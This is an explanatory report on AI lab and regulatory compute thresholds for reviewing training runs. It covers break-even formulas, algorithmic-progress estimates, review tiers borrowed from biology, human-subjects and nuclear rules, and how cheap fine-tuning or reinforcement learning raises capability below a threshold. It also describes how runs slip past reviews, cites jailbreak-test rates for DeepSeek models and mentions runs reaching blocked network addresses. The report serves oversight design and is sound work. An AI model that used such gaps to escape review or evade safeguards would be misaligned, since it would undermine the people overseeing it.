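| 0.1 | 10^10 | 10^15 FLOP |

An exponent of 0.5 (with k at about 6.3 × 10^-15) gives the 10^23 threshold used in earlier examples. With an exponent of 0.1, the laboratory would have to review any experiment that ran for 17 minutes or more on a laptop.

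The threshold also depends on the other inputs. If a is 0.5 and an incident costs $100 million instead of $10 million, the threshold falls a hundredfold, to 10^21 FLOP. If 1,024 chips stand idle during a two-day review, at a cost of about $98,000, the threshold rises to about 10^25 FLOP and only the ten largest runs qualify for review. Idle chips cost more in bigger runs, so if w grew in proportion to compute while risk grew more slowly, reviewing the very largest runs could cost more than it saves. Reviewers can avoid the idle time by finishing before the chips become free.

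The formula's result also depends on whether it uses a run's own compute or its base model's. Run B applies reinforcement learning to the strongest model. With the run's own 10^21 FLOP, the formula gives a 0.02% chance of causing an incident, so a review would save $1,000 on average. With the base model's 10^25 FLOP, the chance is 2% and a review would save $100,000 on average.

A laboratory knows c from its payroll and can estimate w from its own records. It could estimate e by planting flaws in some plans and counting how many the reviewers find. No one can estimate k or a reliably, because that would take data on many incidents across runs of different sizes, and companies have disclosed only a few. H is uncertain because the harm could range from an expensive investigation to a catastrophe. Heim and Koessler think risk estimates would ideally determine which safeguards to use, but consider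 the estimates still too immature for that.

The formula can still show what a proposed threshold assumes. A 10^25 FLOP review threshold for this laboratory, for example, assumes that a review costs about $100,000, or that incidents are much rarer or cheaper than in the worked case.

Different classes of runs can also have different thresholds. The 2023 US executive order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this threshold made sense, because researchers had done little work on scaling laws in biology. Specialized biological tools also need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many more developers.

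### Fixed, relative and step thresholds

A fixed threshold is a set number of FLOP, like the EU's 10^25. Researchers can check a run against it without knowing what anyone else is training. Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that moves automatically because it is set at the compute of the largest current model, or at a tenth of it. The invented laboratory could, for example, review every run that uses at least 1% of the compute of its largest model. If all its runs grew as it bought more chips, the number of reviews would stay roughly the same.

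The trouble is that a relative threshold rises while the compute needed for any given ability falls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose that continues, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Starting from a largest model of 10^25 FLOP, the thresholds would change as follows:

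| Type of threshold | Now | After two years | Equivalent in today's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^23 | 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 |
| 1% of the largest model | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Lowered as algorithms improve | 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 10^23 |

Once a laboratory has much more capable models, the relative threshold would let a researcher train a model from scratch that was better than today's strongest, without any review. That may be acceptable if the laboratory mainly worries about unfamiliar abilities, since it would already have tested much stronger models. It is harder to accept if the laboratory worries about a particular ability, such as breaking into computer systems, because that ability is just as dangerous when the laboratory also has a stronger model.

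Heim and Koessler weigh a similar choice for regulators. A threshold above the current frontier covers the few models most likely to have unprecedented abilities, but it may miss dangerous ones. A threshold at a tenth of the frontier leaves a wide margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler also suggest that regulators could lower a threshold by about a factor of ten to allow for later advances in fine-tuning and other improvements to finished models.

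A step threshold compares a model with the last one the laboratory evaluated. The first company frameworks used step thresholds and measured the step in effective compute, which automatically accounts for better algorithms. However, the laboratory has to forecast the new model's performance to know the size of the step before training. Heim and Koessler add that there is no agreement on which performance measure to use or when to apply it. They think effective compute is currently best suited to use inside companies, which have the tools to measure it.

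A step threshold barely distinguishes between ordinary experiments. Nearly all of the invented laboratory's 22,000 runs are far smaller than the last model it evaluated, so hardly any would trigger a test.

### Steps of 2×, 4× and 6×

Those frameworks used steps of 2× (OpenAI), 4× (Anthropic) and 6× (Google DeepMind). In its comments on OpenAI's framework, SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, called OpenAI's shorter step a substantial improvement on Anthropic's. Its main evidence was that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, emerges fully over a fivefold increase in compute, for which it cited Olsson and colleagues. SaferAI concluded that something else could plausibly change a model's risks over a threefold increase or less, which would make 4× steps potentially unsafe.

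The fivefold example is a clearer argument against 6× steps than against 4× steps. If an ability takes a 5× increase to develop, at least one of a series of tests spaced 4× apart must fall within that range, though possibly so early that the ability is barely visible. With tests spaced 6× apart, the ability could be absent at one test and complete at the next. Tests at 2× steps would fall within the range at least twice. The case against 4× therefore depends on abilities that develop over 3× or less, and SaferAI gave no example of one. OpenAI's tests could also miss an ability that developed over less than 2×.

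Smaller steps between thresholds require more frequent testing. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Testing at every 2× increase in effective compute then takes about four rounds a year, compared with two at 4× and three every two years at 6×. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the yearly number of rounds rises to between five and six at 2×, about three at 4×, and a little over two at 6×.

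Effective compute is also hard to measure precisely. A company can count its FLOP to within a few tens of percent, but if its estimate of the efficiency gain could be wrong by a factor of two, it can't tell whether it has taken a 2× step. One compromise would be to run quick automated tests at every estimated doubling and reserve the slower expert tests for 4× steps.

### How a fixed threshold ages

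Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the need falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute / r^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 3× a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP needs about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. If it falls 6× a year, the capability needs about 2.8 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^25 would miss a model trained with either amount.

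The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Epoch AI, which found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Other methods give similar rates. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared across developers cut compute 7.5-fold over their sample period, about 2.3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates 3.22× a year (90% interval 1.54× to 6.75×) from the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

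Studies of recent models tend to find faster progress. Ho and colleagues estimated about 6×, with a range of 1× to 50× because they were unsure how much capability a model gains from compute alone. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× and an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, which its author says might change from day to day.

The highest estimates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI fitted a line for each capability level through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median slope was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. The paper's forecast for the next year, which also draws on other evidence, is about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Catch-up progress is the kind that matters for a threshold, because the concern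 is how little compute someone needs to match an existing ability. But the method often fits a line to only a few models, and Epoch AI notes that such lines can produce absurd results, including one of 30,000× a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post, argues for a much lower rate. Its author, who admits to having no experience training language models, thinks core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and a 2022 correction to its settings. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so the same one-time invention looks like new progress each time developers train a larger model.

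The post also describes nanochat, a recent small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The post attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 over seven years is about 1.9× a year, and much of it may come from better training data. A reviewer should count gains from data, because a small run that becomes more capable through better data is as concerning as one that does so through a better algorithm.

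| Yearly improvement | Basis | Compute needed after two years, from 10^25 | Time until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Core algorithms only | 5.9 × 10^24 | 18 years |
| 3× | Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, later guess | 10^23 | 2 years |
| 20× | MIRI's overall guess | 2.5 × 10^22 | 1.5 years |
| 60× | MIRI's weighted average | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.1 years |

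The lowest figure is too low for this purpose because it leaves out data and post-training. Choosing between 3× and 10× is much harder. A laboratory that plans for 3× a year when the true rate is 6× will have a threshold four times too high after two years.

Low thresholds may become outdated more slowly than high ones. An earlier estimate put the gain in algorithmic efficiency over ten years at 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the gain at 10^16 FLOP could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35× a year instead of 2.7×. Its experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, far less than most runs that a laboratory would consider reviewing, and didn't test the effect of better data. Mertens and colleagues found the opposite pattern on their benchmark, with the largest reductions in compute at modest levels of capability. Better data and distillation could explain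 the difference, since both can help a small model score well.

Researchers may also have neglected small runs because large ones were available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on compute might lead to algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A strict review threshold might encourage the same work and so become outdated sooner.

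### Moving the threshold

In the break-even formula, better algorithms act like extra compute. If algorithms become g times as efficient, the chance of harm becomes k × (g × C)^a, and the break-even compute falls by a factor of g, whatever the value of a. This is the basic reason to lower a threshold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a ban on training above a fixed amount of compute and argues that governments must lower the limit once developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. This approach would eventually stop working, for instance if a single consumer GPU were enough to train such a model.

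Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic progress sets only the upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. A model of the same ability might do less harm over time if AI helps defenders more than attackers, or if society gets better at handling AI's risks. In the worked case, where a is 0.5, a 42% fall in expected harm would triple the break-even compute and offset a year of 3× algorithmic progress. Regulators may also learn that the models they have been examining are safer than they feared.

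Another reason to raise thresholds is that more runs will exceed them over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in hardware price-performance at about 1.3× a year. Cheaper chips don't make a run of 10^23 FLOP any riskier, but they let more people afford one. For this reason, Heim and Koessler question the EU AI Act's mention of "increased hardware efficiency" as grounds for updating its threshold. Better algorithms also lead more developers to use a given amount of compute, because they can achieve more with it. So algorithmic progress, which is a reason to lower the threshold, also makes a lower threshold harder to enforce.

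Proposals differ on who should change the threshold and when. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit. The panel would act when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best, and it would add a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, but the Act has no formula for adjusting it. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. Heim and Koessler thought the US should reconsider its threshold at least every couple of months.

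A single laboratory can adjust its threshold more easily, because it can measure its own progress. It could train small models with last year's recipe and this year's, compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss, and divide the threshold by the ratio. If the ratio were 3, the invented laboratory's threshold would fall from 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the 1,800 runs between 10^21 and 10^23 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that would add about 430 reviews a quarter, but its reviewers can finish only 300 in total. The laboratory would have to hire more reviewers, shorten the reviews or leave the threshold alone.

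### Too low and too high

A threshold that is too low can make a laboratory less safe, because reviewers spread their time over more runs. The table in the worked case gives a rough idea of the trade-off, assuming that a is 0.5, each run sits in the middle of its compute band, and the ten largest runs use 10^25 FLOP each.

| Threshold | Reviews per quarter | Incidents expected in those runs without review | Reviewer time available per run |
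|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 2,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 200 | 1.4 | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 | 0.2 | 60 days |

With a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, reviewers have time to spend two days on every run, and if that prevents half of the incidents, they stop 0.7 incidents a quarter. At 10^21, each run gets about two and a half hours. Those quick reviews would have to prevent more than 28% of incidents to do better, and they could easily prevent fewer if reviewers got used to approving everything. A threshold of 10^25 would leave reviewers plenty of time but stop only 0.1 incidents a quarter.

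Even the best of these thresholds leaves most of the danger in place. The 20,000 runs below 10^21 FLOP could together cause up to four more incidents a quarter. Each run has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing one, so a $10,000 review would prevent at most $1,000 in expected losses. The laboratory needs a much cheaper safeguard for these runs, such as a secure sandbox or automatic monitoring.

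The US executive order set its general threshold, 10^26 FLOP, above any model of the time, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that crossed it. The largest runs have now probably exceeded that level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Setting a threshold above existing models is reasonable if people are confident that those models are safe, but it means that regulators gain no experience of the process until the models they most worry about arrive.

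A laboratory could check whether its threshold is too high by reviewing a random sample of the runs below it. Incidents would be too rare to count, since the worked case gives only about a 6% chance of finding even one in a sample of 100 runs between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP. Reviewers would need to look for smaller problems, such as credentials that a run doesn't need or attempts to reach a blocked network address. If those were as common in small runs as in large ones, the exponent a would probably be close to zero, and no compute threshold would sort that laboratory's runs well.

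## How do biology, human-subjects research and nuclear plants sort work into tiers?

In the United States, the rules for biology, human-subjects research and nuclear plants require full review for some work and let other work start with little or no review. The tier depends on the kind of harm the work could do, not mainly on its size, and the conditions for skipping review are in writing.

### Biology

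The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has guidelines for experiments with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, meaning genetic material combined or made in the laboratory. The guidelines apply to the institutions it supports.

The scientist who leads a project, the principal investigator, starts from the organism. NIH sorts microbes into four risk groups by how badly they can harm a healthy adult and whether treatments exist. Then the investigator considers what the experiment will do with the organism. Dengue virus belongs to Risk Group 2, for example, but NIH recommends stricter containment when researchers inject it into animals. The result is a containment level from 1 to 4 and one of six categories:

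| Category | Example | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it isn't known to acquire naturally, if that could make a disease harder to control | At least 15 days of public comment, then approval by NIH and the local committee |
| III-B | Copying the gene for a toxin that kills at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight | NIH sets the containment, and the local committee approves |
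| III-C | Putting such DNA or RNA into a research participant | The local committee and any other responsible authorities approve |
| III-D | Modifying a microbe from Risk Groups 2 to 4; growing more than 10 liters of culture | The local committee approves |
| III-E | Creating genetically modified rodents at the lowest containment level | The investigator files a notice when work starts |
| III-F | Certain harmless synthetic DNA | Nothing under the guidelines |

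The local committee is the institution's biosafety committee. For the first four categories, it must approve the investigator's risk assessment and the containment level.

An experiment that fits no other category falls into III-E, so the investigator has to report it. An experiment is exempt only if it matches a written description. Middle Tennessee State University's *Experiments that are Exempt under NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which synthetic DNA and RNA must meet: the material can't replicate in a living cell, isn't designed to insert itself into DNA, and doesn't produce a toxin as potent as those in III-B. An exemption overrides III-D and III-E but not the first three categories.

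A proposed III-A experiment moves down to III-B, and skips the public comment period, if NIH finds it equivalent to one it has already approved.

NIH wants to replace this system. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), all covered research would need approval before it starts, but a single committee member could approve lower-risk work. NIH took comments until October 19, 2026, and the timeline in NIH (2026) scheduled the final policy for the fall.

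The draft would save committees time by letting one member approve work on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines don't permit, according to the comparison table in NIH (2026). It would also slow some low-risk work. An investigator who creates genetically modified rodents at the lowest containment level can currently start as soon as they file a notice, but under the draft they would have to wait for approval.

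### Human-subjects research

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, usually called the Common Rule, covers research on people that US federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. A research ethics committee called an institutional review board applies it. Studies take one of three routes.

To be exempt, a study must fit a listed category. One category, as reproduced by Fresno State, is research on normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings that is unlikely to hurt students' learning or the assessment of teachers. The category doesn't limit the number of students, so a study of 10,000 pupils could qualify. A trial of an untested drug could not, even with only ten volunteers.

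Expedited review is for studies that pose no more than minimal risk and fit a listed category. Experienced board members review these studies without a meeting of the full board. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says that the usual criteria for approval, including informed consent, still apply. The board must keep its other members informed of what the reviewers approve.

All other studies go to the full board.

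The Common Rule describes the exempt categories but lets institutions decide who applies them. Some don't allow researchers to exempt their own work. Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires board review of all AI and machine learning research, even if it involves no human subjects, though it notes that most projects may qualify as exempt.

### Nuclear plants

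A nuclear plant's operator has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows that its safety equipment will work. *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out when the operator may depart from that report without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The operator first decides whether the rule applies. A change counts if it affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how staff control it, or the analysis showing that it works. A test counts if it would use equipment outside the limits in the report or in a way that is inconsistent with its analyses. (The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test in 1986.)

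The operator then checks the proposal against eight criteria. Four concern increases in known risks:

- the frequency of an accident the report already covers
- the consequences of such an accident
- the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions
- the consequences of such a malfunction

A plant needs a license amendment if a change would cause a "more than minimal" increase in any of these, or create the possibility of a new type of accident or of a malfunction with a new result. It also needs one if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, or depart from the report's methods of analysis.

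If the proposal meets none of the criteria and needs no change to the license's technical specifications, the operator can go ahead. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why the proposal needed no license amendment, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC sees the decision only afterwards, and can then inspect the record.

Whether a modification needs approval depends mainly on whether the existing safety analysis still covers the plant. Even a small modification needs approval if it makes a new kind of accident possible, but a large one that stays within the analysis doesn't. One weakness is that the operator compares each change with a safety report that already includes earlier changes, so many minimal increases in risk could add up.

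### Two laboratory screening systems

SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California uses a lighter system for its own projects. Its *ESH Project Review Procedure* (2025) lets familiar work go ahead without a form. The requester must have experience with the activity and be comfortable with its risk. The work must follow existing procedures, use no unusual equipment, and not affect the building or shared utilities. A supervisor must also agree that it is normal work for the requester.

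If any of these conditions fails, the person responsible for the work and a safety coordinator fill in SLAC's *ESH Threshold Review Form* (2026). It has six yes-or-no questions:

1. Are any features that could affect safety new to the organization?
2. Is this a significant change in the scope of the existing operation?
3. Does it introduce hazards that nobody has analyzed and that no procedure covers?
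4. Does it significantly change the hazard of the operation?
5. Is it complex enough that a review would be prudent?
6. Do building rules, the Department of Energy or Stanford's review boards require a review?

If any answer is yes, the work goes to project review. If every answer is no, the building manager and the requester's department head sign the form and the work can proceed. This all happens within the requester's own part of the laboratory, so it is quick, but the people who confirm the answers may also want the project to start.

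Berkeley Lab, another US national laboratory, relies less on judgment. Its safety division assigns each hazard a level from 1 to 3 in advance, and the most serious hazard in an activity sets the level for the whole activity (Berkeley Lab, 2025). Even a small job therefore gets the strictest treatment if it involves one high-level hazard, while adding more low-level hazards never raises the level. Line managers can authorize low- and moderate-level work themselves, but high-level work also needs the safety division's agreement.

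### What the systems have in common

| System | Who sorts the work first | Who checks | What can start without prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Principal investigator | Local committee, and NIH for the top two categories | Exempt work, and work that needs only a notice |
| Common Rule | Depends on the institution | Review board or its members | Exempt studies, if the institution allows it |
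| 10 CFR 50.59 | Plant operator | NRC, afterwards | Changes and tests that meet none of the criteria |
| SLAC | Responsible person and safety coordinator | Building manager and department head | Familiar work within existing procedures |

The NIH guidelines base some thresholds on size, such as the 10-liter limit and the rule that a virus with less than two-thirds of its genome counts as defective. But their most important number, 100 nanograms per kilogram, is a threshold for how poisonous a toxin is. The machine learning equivalent would be a score on a test of dangerous ability rather than a FLOP count.

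Most of the systems also give someone other than the author a say before work starts. NIH's draft goes furthest, because it requires the committee to make its own risk assessment and bars members from reviewing projects they take part in or have a financial interest in. The nuclear rule doesn't, but it requires the operator to write down its reasons for a regulator, which can penalize the operator if they are inadequate.

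### How often people sort their own work wrongly

Tiered review depends on sorting work correctly, and the evidence on sorting errors is mostly indirect. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, told the NRC's commissioners that industry practice under the nuclear rule differed from the staff's expectations in some areas. The NRC later rewrote the entire rule, and its *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gave inspectors new guidance on which changes need a written evaluation and which need approval first. Operators and their regulator had evidently drawn the line in different places after decades of nuclear operation. That gives us reason to expect sorting errors, but we can't infer from it how frequent they are.

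Local biosafety offices also seem to expect mistakes in classification. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells investigators who are unsure of their category to register the experiment. According to the VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System's *IBC Minutes* (2026), the biosafety committee's chair planned a screening form to determine which projects need committee review.

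NIH's draft policy could produce better data, because institutions would have to tell NIH about any failure to obtain committee approval and post the report publicly. Unnoticed errors would still go unreported, so the true rate would be higher than the reported one.

A machine learning laboratory could measure its own error rate more directly by drawing a random sample of runs that their authors had put in the lowest tier and having someone sort them again without seeing the authors' answers. Suppose the invented laboratory checked 300 of its 20,000 smallest runs this way and found no errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 200 runs a quarter. At 15 minutes per run, the check would take one person about nine working days.

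### Where the comparison with machine learning holds

Biology's starting point carries over well: an investigator begins with the parent organism, as a reviewer would begin with the base model. NIH requires enhanced level 3 containment for any virus that contains even one gene from the 1918 pandemic influenza strain. A laboratory could likewise put every run on its strongest model in a high tier, including run B.

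NIH tells investigators to assume at first that every inserted sequence will work as it did in its original organism. A reviewer of run D, the distillation, could likewise assume, until tests show otherwise, that the small model will pick up the strongest model's abilities.

The nuclear rule suits a laboratory that already has safety cases. OpenAI links many research workloads to one approved safety case, but someone has to decide whether that case covers a new run. Questions like those in 10 CFR 50.59 would help, such as whether the run could cause a kind of failure that the safety case doesn't address. Run C, the familiar pre-training run, would probably pass with only a written record.

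### Where it fails

The biggest difference from machine learning is that biologists and nuclear engineers can list many hazards in advance. Dengue virus has a known risk group before anyone designs an experiment with it, while machine learning researchers often discover what a model can do by training and testing it. Nuclear operators also modify a plant whose design stays much the same for decades, but an AI laboratory may replace its strongest model within months and need a new safety analysis each time.

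Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a US policy from July 2026 that covers any biological agent whose study could produce specified dangerous outcomes. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of agents. Institutions must now evaluate all their life sciences research against the policy's criteria, including projects they consider low-risk.

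NIH's draft also warns that a microbe's absence from the risk group lists doesn't make it harmless, and it refers unclassified novel agents to NIH itself. A machine learning lab that copied this rule would put run A, the new architecture, in the top tier, although its model is almost certainly weak. The lab would need an exception for small models trained from scratch.

The 15-day comment period for a III-A experiment is also a problem because it is more than twice as long as run A, which takes about six days on one server.

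In biology, reviewers handle large numbers of experiments by approving whole projects. The Los Angeles committee approves most applications for three years, but every year it reviews work with possible dual use, meaning research that could also be used to cause harm. If the invented laboratory had 100 teams with four approved projects each, three-year approvals would require about 33 reviews a quarter, well within its capacity of 300. Those approvals would cover 264,000 runs, so most of the safety would depend on researchers, or their agents, noticing when a run no longer fits the approved project.

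## How much capability can a run below the threshold add?

A researcher can make a strong model much better at a task with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. They might fine-tune the model, train it further by reinforcement learning, or use its outputs to teach a smaller model. Better software around the model and more computation each time someone uses it can also help without any training, so they add nothing to a count of training FLOP.

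### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare these methods because researchers test them on different tasks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pre-training compute to get the same improvement:

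compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the original model. C′ is the compute a model without the improvement would need to match the improved one.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The base model took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and the fine-tuning about 10^19. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute as Toolformer's base model, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer could also use a translator, but there was no significant gain in translation.

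| Improvement | Gain on the tests it was meant for | One-time compute, as share of pre-training | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Imitating a stronger model (Orca) | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | None | 10× |
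| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
| Agent software that plans and retries (LATS) | More than 10 | None | 80× |

Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the pre-training compute.

These figures are rough and come from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they relied on tests chosen by the inventors of each method. A large gain can also mean that extra pre-training barely helps on that test. Their formula gave a gain of 1,200,000 in mathematics for one model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and whose final answers were chosen by a vote among its own answers. They regard some of these results as implausibly high. They have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative as a group.

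### A fine-tune with a gain of five

Suppose the invented laboratory fine-tunes its strongest model, which took 10^25 FLOP, and the fine-tuning uses 0.1% as much compute. If the gain is 5, the result is as good at the task as a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Compute of the fine-tuning run | 10^22 FLOP |
| Cumulative compute of the new model | 1.001 × 10^25 FLOP |
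| Pre-training compute for equal performance on the task | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

At the prices used earlier, the fine-tuning costs about $22,000, while the extra 4 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training would cost about $88 million.

The run uses a tenth of the compute needed to trigger a 10^23 FLOP threshold. A fine-tune that used the same fraction of its base model's training compute would reach the threshold only if the base model had taken at least 10^26 FLOP. A laboratory that tested its models at every 4× increase in effective compute should test this one, but it wouldn't know that until it had measured the improvement.

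If the gain applied to every kind of task, it would add about 0.27 to the model's score on Ho and colleagues' scale, a quarter of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fine-tuning usually improves a narrower range of tasks.

### Fine-tuning

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on 59,000 questions. They selected 1,000 of these examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning the model on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

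That is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, even if the chips never idled. If Alibaba had trained the base model on only a trillion tokens, it would have used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the fine-tuning added around 0.01% to the training compute.

| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | With longer reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 contest mathematics problems) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
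| GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

The model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on both mathematics tests, but was well behind it in science, where o1-preview scored 73.3%.

The choice of training examples mattered much more to this run's success than the amount of compute. Training on all 59,000 examples, with dozens of times as much compute, brought no substantial improvement over the selected 1,000. Choosing 1,000 examples in simpler ways, such as at random, gave results about 30% worse on AIME 2024. The selection relied on other models, including two Qwen models that attempted every question so that the researchers could discard the easy ones.

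A grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 example solutions to be correct, so the Qwen model can't have simply learned right answers from them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which revisits the experiment, concludes that the ability to reason was already "latent in pretrained weights" and that fine-tuning brought it out.

### Reinforcement learning on a strong base model

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 37 billion active parameters. The base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with answers that software could check. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and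 training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that question.

That makes about 5.3 million attempts. If they averaged 3,000 to 10,000 tokens each, the run used between 5 × 10^21 and 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the base model's compute. Under a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, it would not have been reviewed. However, a researcher who applied the hardware formula to the 101,000 chip-hours, with 35% utilization, would have got about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and sent the run for review.

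The run looks larger when measured in dollars, because chips are inefficient at generating text. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1, including R1-Zero, at $294,000, which excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, gives $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, so R1 added about 5% to the cost.

DeepSeek also made an ordinary chat model, V3, from the same base, which makes a good comparison:

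| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software fixes) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |

Memorization doesn't explain the improvement in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, R1 averaged 11.3 problems out of 15 and V3 averaged 3.3. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they took so long to score, which probably explains the much smaller gain in software engineering.

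*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the same unevenness. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight contests rose from 17.8% to 39.9%, more than twice the score of the untrained 8-billion-parameter version. Training on code for 300 steps raised the smaller model's average on coding tests by only 0.8 points.

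Better training methods can also improve the result without more compute. *DAPO* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 30% on AIME 2024 when trained with DeepSeek's basic algorithm, and changes to the algorithm and data handling raised that to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model and twice as many training steps.

### Does a review of the base model cover these gains?

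Someone who favors a threshold could reply that these low-compute runs only work because somebody already trained a model with far more compute, and that the laboratory would have reviewed that model. There is good evidence that the runs depend on the earlier model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning raised its own large base model to 77.9% on AIME 2024 but raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only to 47.0%. DeepSeek concludes that pre-trained models have a lot of potential for reasoning, which reinforcement learning can unlock. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a base model's compute predicts the ceiling for models adapted from it.

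The second half is weaker because a review usually tests a model in its current state. A reviewer who tested V3 in December 2024 would have found that it solved about 40% of the AIME problems, but a month later R1 solved 80%.

V3's safety results didn't hold for R1 either. When DeepSeek tested the models with prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time and R1 85.9%. DeepSeek's separate filtering system brought both rates below 5%, but anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter. DeepSeek adds that better reasoning makes the model's dangerous plans more workable.

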